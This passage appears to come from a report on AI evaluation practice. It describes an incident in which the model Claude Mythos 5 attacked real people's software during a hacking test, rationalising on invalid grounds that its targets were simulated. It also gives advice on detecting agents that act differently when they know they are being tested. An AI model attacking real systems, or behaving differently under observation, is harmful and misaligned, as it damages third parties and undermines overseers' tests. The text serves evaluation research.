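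AISI gives similar advice after an incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a test of its hacking skills. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In replications, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

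The best precaution in placement tests is to make the moved object unremarkable, for example by choosing tasks in which objects appear in new places anyway. Testers can also run the same levels with and without a sentence telling the agent that it is being tested and what the test measures. If the agent goes to the object much more often with the sentence than without it, its choices depend partly on what it infers the tester wants.
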